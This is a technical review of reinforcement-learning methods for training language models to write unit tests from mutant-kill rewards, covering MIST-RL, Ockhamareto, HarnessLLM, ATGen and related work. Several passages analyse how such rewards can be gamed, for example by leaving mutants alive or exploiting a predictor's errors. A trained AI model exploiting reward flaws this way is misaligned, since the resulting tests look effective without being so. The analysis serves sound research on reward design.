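The choice of training operators matters less if tests for one set of operators also kill the mutants of other operators. Offutt, Lee and colleagues studied this in *An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutation Operators*, using ten small Fortran programs and a tool with 22 operators. They generated tests until they had killed every killable mutant from five operators that change expressions. Papadakis and colleagues describe these five as the usual minimum set.

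On average, the tests killed 99.5% of the killable mutants from all 22 operators, and the lowest figure for any program was 98.7%. The tests were designed to kill the mutants from the five operators, which made up 2,151 of the 9,587, but they also killed more than 99% of the rest.

Transfer in the other direction was less reliable. Tests for the other 17 operators killed an average of 97.3% of all mutants, but only 80.7% on a program that finds the median of three numbers. That program consists mostly of comparisons, and about 33 of its 115 mutants from the five expression operators survived. Killing expression mutants seems to require precise inputs that also catch cruder faults, while tests for cruder faults can miss the subtler ones. MIST-RL's operators include versions of four of the five expression operators.

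These percentages include subsumed mutants, which are redundant and inflate a score. *How effective are mutation testing tools?* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) removed them and found that tests transferred much less well between tools. For 12 Java methods, students and researchers wrote tests that killed every killable mutant from one tool, then ran those tests on another tool's mutants. The tools were Major, PIT, muJava and PIT-RV, a research version of PIT with more operators.

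| Tests written for | Mutants from | Killed, all mutants | Killed, redundant ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | PIT-RV | 96.9% | 72.1% |
| PIT-RV | Major | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Major | muJava | 96.7% | 85.3% |
| muJava | Major | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| PIT | Major | 95.2% | 79.7% |

The worst case was a method called `addNode`. Major's tests killed 82% of all its PIT-RV mutants but only 5 of the 23 that were not redundant.

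Some of the gaps come from a tool's implementation details. PIT-RV mutates compiled code, in which a comparison with zero stores no constant, so it never changes `u > 0` to `u > 1`. Major does make that change, but it doesn't change `==` to `>`, and its tests missed such a mutant in a method that decodes names. A test writer could learn blind spots like these from a tool without its score revealing them.

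The tools differed less on real faults. Kintis and colleagues used 125 Defects4J faults that automatically generated tests had found. They counted a fault as revealed if at least one mutant was killed only by tests that also found the fault. PIT-RV revealed 122, PIT 115 and Major 114. These may be the easier faults, since the generated tests missed the other 232 in the collection.

A high score on mutants from a second rule-based tool may therefore overstate what a test writer has learned, unless the score excludes redundant mutants. Neither the MIST-RL paper nor the Ockhamareto paper reports such a score.

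### How MIST-RL rewards a test

Zhu and colleagues started with CodeRM-8B, a model that others had trained to write tests for choosing among candidate programs. They trained it further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same task. They used eight attempts per task.

The reward takes the tests in a suite one at a time:

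- A test that fails on the reference program gets a fixed penalty.
- A test that passes but kills no new mutant gets −0.5 × e^(t/10), where t is its position in the suite.
- A test that kills N new mutants gets 0.05 × quality + β × N × (1 + M/100), where M is the number of mutants of the program.

The quality term favours specific assertions, such as exact equality. The penalty for a redundant test grows from 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth. The paper gives β as 3 in its list of settings but as 1 in its pseudocode. It also describes giving more weight to mutants in complex code, but the pseudocode weights all of a program's mutants equally.

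Suppose the model tests `fare` at 17, 18 and 10. With β = 1 and the quality term left out, the rewards are:

| Test | New kills | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10 | 10 × 1.18 = 11.80 |
| 18 | 7 | 7 × 1.18 = 8.26 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.5 × e^0.3 = −0.67 |

The total is 19.39. Replacing the last test with one at 19 would kill the remaining mutant and raise the total to 21.24.

The paper's equations then divide the total by the square root of the number of tests. The suite of 17, 18 and 19 gets 21.24/√3 = 12.3, while 17 and 18 alone get 20.06/√2 = 14.2, so the writer scores higher by leaving the last mutant alive. The pseudocode omits this division, and without it the full suite scores higher.

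The tests' new kills add up to the number of mutants that the suite kills, regardless of the order of the tests. GRPO also gives the whole suite a single reward, so the model gets no direct signal about how much each test contributed. Apart from scaling, the reward amounts to the ordinary mutation score with a penalty for redundant tests and a small bonus for quality.

Removing the penalty more than doubled the size of suites on HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval, from 6.14 tests to 14.20, with little change in the score. In another variant, the reward ignored earlier tests and so counted repeated kills of the same mutant, and the kill rate fell from 74.03% to 65.1%.

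### What MIST-RL's 74% measures

Zhu and colleagues compared the trained model with CodeRM-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B. DS-1000 is a collection of data-science problems. The paper uses "Valid" for the rate at which tests pass on the correct program.

| Benchmark | Measure | CodeRM-8B | Qwen3-14B | MIST-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Mutants killed | 45.53% | 58.69% | 74.03% |
| | Valid | 70.61% | 74.31% | 74.86% |
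| MBPP+ | Mutants killed | 61.08% | 66.50% | 70.27% |
| | Valid | 72.67% | 80.24% | 77.54% |
| DS-1000 | Mutants killed | 49.08% | 53.20% | 57.90% |
| | Valid | 62.47% | 67.50% | 68.12% |

The headline gain of 28.5 points over CodeRM-8B is for HumanEval+. On the other two benchmarks the gain is about nine points.

The same operators probably produced the mutants for both these kill rates and the training reward. The paper describes the evaluation mutants as part of the benchmarks, but it attributes the only one it examines in detail to the researchers' own mutation engine. It also doesn't name the training programs, so readers can't check whether they overlap with the test programs.

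That mutant shows the recipe at its best. The program checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and tries each rotation with `range(1, len(arr))`. The mutant starts the range at 2, so it skips the first rotation. CodeRM-8B's tests included [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which a later rotation sorts, so both versions return true. The MIST-RL model tested [2, 1], which only the skipped rotation can sort. The mutant only increases a constant by one, but the same test would also catch a real off-by-one mistake.

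#### A filter that may remove the hard mutants

To save time, the reward program first selects "vulnerable" mutants and ignores the rest. The appendix defines these as mutants that "cause the canonical solution to fail" or that a smoke test (a basic check that the program works at all) can kill. The first condition makes no sense as written, because a mutant is a separate, altered copy of the correct solution and cannot make the original fail.

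Read literally, the second half would remove the mutants that call for careful testing. With smoke tests of `fare` at 10 and 40, the filter would keep 15 mutants and discard the three that only a test at 17 or 18 can kill. A writer that had already tested 10 and 40 would then be penalised for adding a test at the boundary. The filter would also discard the mutant that skips a rotation if the smoke test used [3, 4, 5, 1, 2].

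The researchers may have meant mutants that fail the benchmark's own tests. That filter would be reasonable and would mainly remove equivalent mutants. The test with [2, 1] fits this reading better, but confirming it would require checking the code.

#### Choosing among candidate programs

The paper's best evidence that doesn't depend on its own mutation operators comes from real mistakes by a language model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote ten candidate solutions to each HumanEval+ problem. The test writer then wrote test suites for several of the candidates, and the candidate that passed the most suites was selected.

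This method picked a correct program for 80 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems (48.78%) with MIST-RL and 75 (45.73%) with CodeRM-8B. Picking at random would succeed about 22.5% of the time, and always picking a correct program when there was one would succeed 70.12% of the time. With 20 candidates, the method picked a correct program for 103 problems with MIST-RL and 101 with CodeRM-8B.

A difference of five problems is weak evidence. Even if MIST-RL lost none of the problems that CodeRM-8B got right, all five would favor the same model by chance one time in 16. The contrast with the 28.5-point gain in kills is still striking. It may arise partly because the test writer always saw a correct program in training but now sees candidates that may be wrong. If a test's expected output matches a wrong candidate's output, the test can raise that candidate's score.

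### How Ockhamareto rewards a test

Ockhamareto keeps the mutation score as its main reward but adds a signal for each test. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 10,500 Python functions with mutants from Cosmic Ray. For each function, the model writes eight complete test suites. Each suite first gets a basic reward of up to 0.2 for valid tests and up to 0.8 for the mutation score.

A suite earns a bonus if it is on the Pareto front, meaning that no other suite in the group is at least as good on both quality and length and better on one of them. If one suite scores 0.7 with two tests, another scores 0.8 with four, and a third scores 0.7 with four, only the first two are on the front.

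The bonus is 0.15 for being on the front plus up to 0.15 more for being among its shortest suites. The second part penalizes extra tests, although Huang and colleagues present the bonus as a way to avoid setting a fixed penalty for each one. Being shortest can make up for a mutation score up to 19 points lower. If all the tests are valid, a single test that kills 40% of the mutants can earn 0.2 + 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.82, while five tests that kill 55% earn 0.2 + 0.44 + 0.15 = 0.79.

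The other addition credits each test with the mutants it is the first to kill. In the paper's example, three valid tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. Their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, with a mean of 0.14. Subtracting the mean and halving the result gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. Training adds each test's number to the signal for that test's tokens, which encourages the first test and discourages the other two.

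The second test in that example killed two mutants that the first one missed, yet it gets almost as little credit as the useless third test. This low credit matters because valuable tests often kill few new mutants. In the 357-fault study, triggering tests that ran no new code killed an average of two new mutants each.

The credit also depends on the order of the tests, as `fare` shows:

| Order | Credit for 17 | Credit for 18 | Credit for 19 |
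|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 18, 19 | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.14 |
| 19, 18, 17 | +0.08 | −0.11 | +0.03 |

The boundary test at 18 gets a small push up in one order and the largest push down in the other, though the suite contains the same tests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards early tests and consider it useful because developers run the first few tests most often.

### Results on five benchmarks

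Huang and colleagues also trained the same model with the basic reward alone and with their own version of MIST-RL. UnLeakedTestBench (ULT) contains Python functions like those in the training set. TestGenEval-Lite uses code from large projects such as Django. CodeContests contains programming-contest problems, and here the faults are wrong solutions that people submitted. The table gives the share of faults that the first five tests of each suite caught:

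| Benchmark | Faults | Untrained | Basic reward | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | Cosmic Ray | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| HumanEval+ | Cosmic Ray | 69.1% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| MBPP+ | Cosmic Ray | 58.5% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | Cosmic Ray | 16.6% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |
| CodeContests | Human mistakes | 11.6% | 10.0% | 32.4% | 44.6% |

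The model learned very little from the basic reward. Adding just the bonus for short suites raised the ULT score to 41.2%, and adding just the credit for each test raised it to 40.0%.

On ULT, Ockhamareto used an average of 2.60 tests and MIST-RL 4.67, but neither number is the length of a typical suite. Ockhamareto wrote 3.02 tests on average, and the 2.60 apparently counts the roughly 15% of suites that didn't run as having no tests. The MIST-RL model wrote at least 12 on average, but the researchers scored only the first five. The difference in length is therefore larger than the reported averages suggest, but the MIST-RL model also gets no credit for most of its tests. Ockhamareto's first test alone caught 33.3%.

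Suites that don't run also explain part of the gain from training. The untrained model usually writes 11 or 12 tests for a ULT function, yet it averages only 2.53 tests when at most the first five are counted, so about half its suites must have failed to run and scored zero. On HumanEval+, where nearly all the untrained model's suites ran, Ockhamareto's gain is 12.5 points, compared with 35.4 on ULT.

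The comparison with MIST-RL has another weakness. Huang and colleagues describe MIST-RL as writing one test per turn, but the prompt in the original paper asks for a complete test class, so their version may differ from the one Zhu and colleagues used.

#### Did the writer learn Cosmic Ray's habits?

CodeContests is the only benchmark in the table whose faults did not come from the generator used in training. Wrong tests do not seem to have inflated its scores. Only 13.8% of the untrained model's tests on it were valid, so that model would have scored far above 11.6% if a wrong test could count as catching a fault.

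Much of the improvement on CodeContests comes from a higher share of valid tests, which rose to 64.1% with MIST-RL and 61.5% with Ockhamareto. Since those shares are close, Ockhamareto's lead of 12.2 points must come mostly from better tests. The lead is smaller than the 18.6 points on ULT but larger than the 7.1 on HumanEval+ and 3.8 on MBPP+, where Cosmic Ray generates the faults. If the test writer had mainly learned to catch that tool's faults, its lead should have been smallest on CodeContests, where the faults are human mistakes.

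This is the best evidence so far that training on rule-based mutants can improve the detection of real mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the fault source from that of the programs, because no benchmark has both kinds of fault. Contest submissions may also be wrong on many inputs. Since every model trained on Cosmic Ray mutants, the experiment doesn't show whether training on mutants from a language model would have worked better.

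#### Three tests for everything

The writer did learn to keep its suites short. At least 90% of its ULT suites have no more than three tests, and the longest has six. But the number of useful tests varies widely between functions. For 100 functions, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 suites from each of the four models and looked for the point beyond which extra tests added little. The median was three tests and the range was one to 14. Neither the function's length nor its complexity predicted the number.

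Even that median may partly reflect the habit, because Ockhamareto supplied 61% of the suites on the pooled fronts. A short suite does the most harm when a function needs a dozen tests, since the missing tests are likely to be for the function's rarer cases.

Training also made the model less careful about validity than it could have been. Without credit for each test, 77.1% of its ULT tests were valid, but with it only 68.8% were. MIST-RL had a higher share of valid tests on four of the five benchmarks, and on TestGenEval-Lite the gap was 85.0% to 57.6%. Larger models killed more mutants after Ockhamareto training, but a smaller share of their tests was valid:

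| Model size | Mutants killed | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 49.9% | 68.8% |
| 9 billion | 54.3% | 64.2% |
| 27 billion | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The basic reward gives validity a quarter of the weight of the mutation score, so a test writer can increase its total reward by attempting riskier tests. But in practice, a developer has to investigate every test that fails on correct code.

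### Predicting the score without running the tests

Running the mutants takes up much of the training time. Huang and colleagues built the mutants in advance, which cut the delay for each suite from about 110 seconds to one second, but running tests still took about 60% of the total time. Large projects that are slow to build would take far longer.

In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the results of a new test without running it. The model reads the source file, the existing tests and the new test, then predicts whether the new test will pass, whether it will increase coverage and whether it will raise the mutation score. The training labels came from actual runs in Java, Python and Go, with a rule-based mutation tool for each language. The researchers report that a 22-billion-parameter version judged all their samples in under three hours, while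 building and running everything took days.

On the mutation question, the best average model had an F1 score of 0.63, where 1 means perfect precision and recall. The same model scored 0.56 before training. To see how the errors add up, Bruches and colleagues compared the predicted and actual shares of useful tests, meaning valid tests that increase coverage or the mutation score:

| Test writer | Language | Actual share | Predicted share |
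|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Go | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | Java | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Python | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | All three | 36% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All three | 8% | 27% |

The overall figure for GPT-5 looks accurate only because errors in different languages cancel out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prediction is more than three times too high.

Bruches and colleagues suggest using RM-RF as a training reward but have not tried it. A test writer trained this way could exploit RM-RF's mistakes as well as the biases of the mutation tool behind its labels. For example, RM-RF is particularly bad at detecting missing dependencies, so a test that can't run because it relies on one could still be rewarded if it looked like a test that kills mutants. Using RM-RF only to discard unpromising tests, and running the rest, would prevent the writer from being rewarded for tests that don't work.

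## Training a test writer on bugs written by language models: HarnessLLM and ATGen

Like DeepSeek-V3, most language models tend to write mutants that add a literal, a fixed value such as 7 or `true`. In Wang and colleagues' data, literals make up 39% to 48% of the added code elements for six of the seven models that used the LLMut prompt, and 42% to 46% for BugFarm. Expressions with two operands, such as `a > b`, are the second most common for every language model, at 12% to 26%.

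A test writer could exploit this. In the shipping function `fee`, a model might replace the condition `total >= 50` with `True`, or replace one of the two returned fees with another number. Tests at 20 and 80 kill all of these mutants if they check the exact fee. The writer could earn much of the reward by testing each side of every condition once. It would have no reason to test 50, the boundary that a rule-based generator changes, or 49.60, which exposes the rounding mistake.

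Other mutants don't follow a simple rule. In a charting program, GPT mixed up two variables named `leftBlock` and `rightBlock`, and the test that triggers a real bug in the same code did not kill the mutant. Another mutant turned an `else` into an `else if` whose condition uses a variable from elsewhere in the method.

The prompt affects the pattern more than the model does. With GPT-4o, literals are 45% of the additions under LLMut's prompt, 42% under BugFarm's and 24% under LLMorpheus's. With DeepSeek-V3, the shares are 44%, 46% and 30%. Changing the model while keeping LLMut's prompt makes less difference, except with StarChat, where the share is 23%. Someone who wants varied training mutants may gain more from adding a second prompt than from adding a second model.

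The example bugs in the prompt seem to matter less. LLMut's six examples introduce only one new kind of code element, far fewer than the mutants do, so the models are not just copying them. When Wang and colleagues changed the number or choice of examples, the coupling rate stayed between 35% and 39%. But the coupling rate doesn't measure which kinds of mistakes the mutants contain, so those could change while the rate stayed the same.

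Asking a model directly for bugs may make them less varied. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model that plants bugs and then repairs them made superficial one-line changes when the prompt simply asked for a bug. Prompts that encouraged it to remove a lot of code, or to draw on a project's past changes, gave better training material. *BugPilot* (2025) instead has an agent add a new feature to a project and collects the cases where the agent accidentally breaks an existing test. These bugs were harder for models to fix than the ones the agent planted on purpose.

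### HarnessLLM: learning from failed solutions

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HarnessLLM*, also trained a test writer on accidental bugs, which models made without being asked to plant any. They had four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) solve programming problems. They kept up to two solutions per problem that passed some of its tests but not all, favouring those that passed the most. These programs are not mutants of the reference program and may share almost no lines with it.

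The test writer receives the problem description and a faulty program, but not the reference program. Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of test. An input-output test consists of an input and the exact answer. A test harness is a small program that generates inputs, often at random, and checks each output. For example, a harness for a sorting program can check that the output is in order and contains the original numbers, without being given the answer.

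The reward has three levels. Suppose the faulty version of `fee` has `>` where `>=` belongs:

| Reward | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference program passes and the faulty one fails | `fee(50)` should be 0 |
| 0.1 | The inputs are valid and expose a difference, but the check is wrong or too weak | `fee(50)` should be 7 |
| 0 | Anything else | `fee(20)` should be 5 |

Apart from the 0.1 for a good input, this is a mutation score with a single faulty program in place of the mutants.

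Liu and colleagues first had Qwen3-32B write tests, kept the successful ones and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate them. They then trained Qwen3-4B further with reinforcement learning on 12,043 examples.

### Bugs from a familiar writer and a new one

The evaluation uses problems from LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, two sources of programming-contest tasks. The "seen" bugs come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the four models that supplied the training bugs. The "unseen" bugs come from Qwen3-14B, which supplied none, so it acts as a held-out generator. The table gives the percentage of attempts that exposed the bug with a valid test:

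| Test writer | LiveCodeBench, seen | LiveCodeBench, unseen | Codeforces, seen | Codeforces, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, input-output | 54.8 | 23.0 | 67.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, harness | 55.1 | 22.4 | 54.8 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only, input-output | 42.9 | 17.3 | 59.5 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only, harness | 42.1 | 16.3 | 46.0 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning, input-output | 65.1 | 33.3 | 72.2 | 32.4 |
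| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning, harness | 69.9 | 37.2 | 74.4 | 37.9 |

The trained writers find about half as many of the unseen bugs. Much of this fall must come from harder bugs rather than overfitting to the training bugs, because Qwen3-32B was not trained on either source and its results fall too. On LiveCodeBench, the input-output rate drops by 31.8 points for both the trained writer and Qwen3-32B, and the harness rate drops by 32.7 points for both. Qwen3-14B is a stronger programmer, so its failed solutions pass more tests, and the problems it fails to solve are probably harder too.

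A more informative comparison is how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation on each set of bugs. It adds fewer percentage points on the unseen bugs, but percentage points are hard to compare when the starting rates are so different. The next table therefore also gives the change in the odds, which are the number of bugs found for each one missed. In the first row, the odds on the seen bugs rise from 42.9/57.1 = 0.75 to 65.1/34.9 = 1.87, a factor of 2.5.

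| Gain from reinforcement learning | Points, seen | Points, unseen | Odds, seen | Odds, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output, LiveCodeBench | 22.2 | 16.0 | ×2.5 | ×2.4 |
| Input-output, Codeforces | 12.7 | 9.3 | ×1.8 | ×1.6 |
| Harness, LiveCodeBench | 27.8 | 20.9 | ×3.2 | ×3.0 |
| Harness, Codeforces | 28.4 | 12.6 | ×3.4 | ×1.8 |

By this measure, nearly all of the gain carries over to the new bug writer in all four rows except the harness on Codeforces. Part of the shortfall there comes from invalid tests, which have little to do with the bug writer's habits. Reinforcement learning cut the share of harnesses that wrongly reject the reference program from 46.9% to 19.1% on the seen set, but only from 45.2% to 26.8% on the unseen set, where the harder problems make it more difficult to write a correct check.

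These results are reassuring, but the test is mild. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the test writer, and all four training bug writers are also Qwen models or derived from one. The sets are also small, with 76 to 100 bugs each. A rate of 37% on the 93 unseen LiveCodeBench bugs has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points.

#### The Llama result

Liu and colleagues do see overfitting in a second experiment, which used Llama 3.2 3B as the test writer:

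| Llama 3.2 3B after reinforcement learning | LiveCodeBench, seen | LiveCodeBench, unseen | Codeforces, seen | Codeforces, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | 30.3 | 8.3 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| Harness | 31.4 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 21.6 |

Input-output tests and harnesses do about equally well on the seen bugs, but harnesses find twice as many of the unseen ones. HarnessLLM concludes that input-output testing risks overfitting to a particular distribution of bugs.

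The paper's other measurements suggest a different explanation, that Llama more often gets the expected output wrong on harder problems. A test writer that had learned patterns specific to the training bugs should choose worse inputs for new bugs. On LiveCodeBench, the share of Llama's input-output attempts with an input that exposes the bug falls from 47.0% to 21.0%. But the share for untrained Qwen3-32B falls in about the same proportion, from 56.7% to 25.0%, and the same is true on Codeforces. Llama's tests also become much less reliable, with the invalid share rising from 42.3% to 61.8% on LiveCodeBench. An input-output test requires the model to work out the exact answer, and a small model will often fail at that on harder problems. The paper gives no results for Llama before reinforcement learning, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

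A test writer that produces harnesses may still be less prone to learning habits, because drawing many random inputs makes it depend less on guessing the likely mistake. In a version with one input generator per harness, running the generator 20 times instead of once raised the rate on the unseen LiveCodeBench bugs from 37.1% to 42.5%. With input-output tests, using 20 instead of one lowered the rate from 33.9% to 18.3%, because one wrong expected output invalidates the whole set.

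Liu and colleagues also used the trained test writers to choose among eight candidate solutions to each of 341 LiveCodeBench problems. When Qwen3-32B wrote the candidates, choosing the one that passed the most tests raised the success rate from 63.5% to 69.5% with harnesses and to 67.5% with input-output tests. They did not try this with an untrained test writer, so the selection method may account for as much of the improvement as the training does.

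### ATGen: replacing each bug that the writer catches

HarnessLLM's training bugs are fixed in advance, so many become too easy as the writer improves. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, replace them during training:

1. The test writer reads a problem and a faulty solution, then writes one input and its expected output.
2. The system checks the expected output against a reference solution and runs the test on the faulty one.
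3. If the test exposes the bug, GPT-4o-mini attempts the problem again, several times if necessary. The system looks for an attempt that passes this test but fails the problem's human-written tests.
4. That attempt replaces the old faulty solution in the training data.

For instance, if the writer catches the `>` bug in `fee` with a test at 50, the replacement solution might handle 50 correctly but round the total first. The test at 50 then no longer earns the full reward, and the writer has to find an input such as 49.60.

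This is the adaptive version. An "unconditional" version looks for a replacement whether or not the writer caught the bug. In both, the reward has three equally weighted parts: a correct expected output, a bug exposed by a correct test, and the required answer format. A correct test in the required format therefore earns two-thirds of the full reward even if it misses the bug.

Li, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way and tested it on 911 faulty solutions. UTGen, an earlier test writer, learned only by imitation.

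| Test writer | Correct expected output | Bug exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo, untrained for this task | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed bugs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, unconditional replacement | 75.0% | 34.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, adaptive replacement | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds about 20 points. Replacing the bugs adds at most three more points, or 27 of the 911 solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the adaptive version adds one point and the unconditional version adds 2.4.

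The extra gain is also no larger on difficult bugs. With the test set split into three equal groups by how often the untrained model exposed each bug, adaptive replacement raised the rate by 3.3 points on the easiest group, 3.0 on the middle one and 2.6 on the hardest. If the loop mainly taught the writer to find subtle faults, the hardest group should have gained the most.

Changing the reward made little difference to the share of valid tests that exposed a bug either. In one experiment with fixed bugs, that share was about 30% whether the reward went to any input that exposed a bug, even when the expected output was wrong, or only to valid tests that exposed one. The first reward produced inputs that exposed a bug more often (62.6% of the time, compared with 47.5%), but this didn't raise the share of valid tests because the inputs most likely to reveal a mistake are often the ones whose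 correct output is hardest to work out.

#### Natural errors against bugs on request

One of ATGen's smaller experiments comes close to comparing two sources of bugs. The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to write a solution with subtle flaws that would pass the current test, instead of waiting for it to make a suitable mistake. This is cheaper, but they worried that the bugs would be unnatural.

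| Source of replacement bugs | Unconditional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 34.6% | 36.2% |
| Bugs on request | 30.7% | 32.7% |

(The main results give 37.0% for the adaptive version with natural errors. The difference may come from a separate training run.)

The test writer trained without any replacements exposed 34.0% of the bugs, so the requested bugs reduced performance. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that training on artificial bugs makes a test writer worse at finding realistic ones.

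The test set can't fully support that conclusion, because it too consists of GPT-4o-mini's natural errors. This gave the test writer trained on natural errors an advantage, and a test set of requested bugs might have reversed the ranking. The evaluation includes no bugs from people or other models, which would show whether natural errors are better training material in general.

### When the bug writer learns too

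When a bug writer and a test writer train each other, the bugs can drift away from real faults. The bug writer is rewarded for bugs that the test writer misses, so it may settle on strange ones that no programmer would produce, while the test writer gets good at catching those. ATGen limits this risk because its bug writer, GPT-4o-mini, does not learn. ATGen only selects from the model's ordinary mistakes, and it soon runs short of useful ones. Raising the limit from 20 attempts to 30 increased the share of replacement bugs only from 23.0% to 23.7%.

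*Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write solutions and another to test them, with opposing rewards. Using separate models prevents a single model from writing easy tests for its own code. The system also stores past failures and reuses them in training so that neither model loses what it learned earlier. The paper reports that the resulting tests reveal bugs better than those from supervised training or a larger model, but the test writer could still depend on the kinds of bugs its partner tends to write.

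*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) measured drift directly, though it pairs bug writing with repair instead of test writing. A single 7-billion-parameter model alternates between breaking correct programs and fixing them. A bug earns the full reward if between one and three of four repair attempts succeed. The reward does not depend on whether the bug is realistic.

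To test the result, the researchers built a benchmark of 127 programming tasks, each with four faulty versions from different sources. The four versions share the same task and unit tests and differ only in the bug. When the researchers converted each bug into a vector, most of its nearest neighbours came from the same source, even after they excluded bugs in the same task, so the bugs evidently have features that identify their source.

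The success rate rose early in training and then fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues reduced this drift by "anchoring" the training to a pool of up to 900 reference bugs. The fixer practises on some of them, and the bug writer earns a bonus for changes that resemble them. These are the percentages of bugs that each version repaired:

| Training bugs | Human | Human-edited model code | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS 20B |
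|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Rule-like changes | 59.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Free changes | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Free changes, human reference bugs | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Free changes, model reference bugs | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Free changes, all four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

In the row for rule-like changes, the model could only choose from a set of syntax-tree mutations. That version did worse than the untrained model on three of the four sources, while the version that allowed free changes did better than the untrained model on all four. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of training bug so far, and it favours bugs written by language models, but it measured how well models repair bugs, which is a different skill from writing tests that expose them.

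The evidence for drift is less clear than the paper suggests. In a second table, the version with free changes scores only 31.7% on human bugs, about half the 63.7% above. The higher score is better than the untrained model's, but the lower one is much worse. The two scores may come from different points in training, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The bugs labeled "human" are planted, because the researchers asked annotators to break a correct program. The Qwen and GPT-OSS bugs are natural errors from failed solutions. None of the four columns contains historical bugs like those in Defects4J.

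### A warning from bug detectors

Researchers met the same problem earlier with bug detectors, which read code and predict whether it is wrong without running it. Real bugs are scarce, so researchers trained many detectors on planted ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model to detect when code uses the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on new planted bugs. When they replaced those with real bugs from GitHub, its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) fell by 7 percentage points and its recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56. When they added enough correct code to imitate a normal project, only 3% of its warnings were correct.

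The 56-point drop alone doesn't prove that the model had learned the habits of the bug generator, since real bugs may simply be harder to notice. Another of their experiments deals with this by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training bugs. After a first round of training on planted bugs, the detector had a second round on mostly correct code with a few hundred bugs, either planted or real:

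| Bugs in the second round | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Real | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

Both detectors are tested on the same real bugs, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the difference. The detector learned something from the real training bugs that the planted ones did not provide. Mixing real and planted bugs in a single round worked badly because the planted bugs far outnumbered the real ones.

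Training the bug maker did not solve the problem. BugLab, an earlier system, trains a model to plant bugs that its detector will miss. A detector trained on these bugs found and located 15.5% of the real wrong-variable bugs, compared with 15.8% for one trained on randomly planted bugs. For real wrong-operator bugs, the figures were 37.3% and 36.5%.

A test writer can rely less on how the code looks, because its test has to make the faulty program fail. But the writers in HarnessLLM and ATGen read the faulty program, so they could use an odd-looking line to decide what to test. A writer that sees only the reference program, as in MIST-RL, can't do this, though it can still learn which inputs tend to expose bugs.

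### The missing experiment

Neither HarnessLLM nor ATGen compares rule-based mutants with language-model mutants as training material. To compare them directly, researchers could train one copy of a test writer on rule-based mutants from a tool such as Major, a second copy on language-model mutants from a tool such as LLMut, and a third on an equal mixture. Each copy would then write tests for new programs, and the researchers would score those tests on each kind of mutant and on real bugs.

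The numbers below are invented. They show why scoring a single trained writer on two sources is not enough:

| Test writer | If B is harder: A | If B is harder: B | If B is harder: real bugs | If writers learn habits: A | If writers learn habits: B | If writers learn habits: real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Trained on A | 80 | 50 | 55 | 80 | 50 | 35 |
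| Trained on B | 80 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 80 | 35 |

The writer trained on A scores 80 on A and 50 on B in both cases. In the first, B's mutants are harder for every writer, and training on either source raises the writer's score by 20 points on everything. In the second, the sources are equally difficult, but training raises the writer's score only on the source it trained on, and not on real bugs.

The full grid makes it possible to calculate the average advantage of training on the source used in the test. If A→B is the score on B of a writer trained on A, then

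home advantage = ½ [(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)]

Each bracket compares two writers on the same mutants, so the difficulty of those mutants cancels out. The result is ½ [(80 − 80) + (50 − 50)] = 0 in the first case and ½ [(80 − 50) + (80 − 50)] = 30 in the second.

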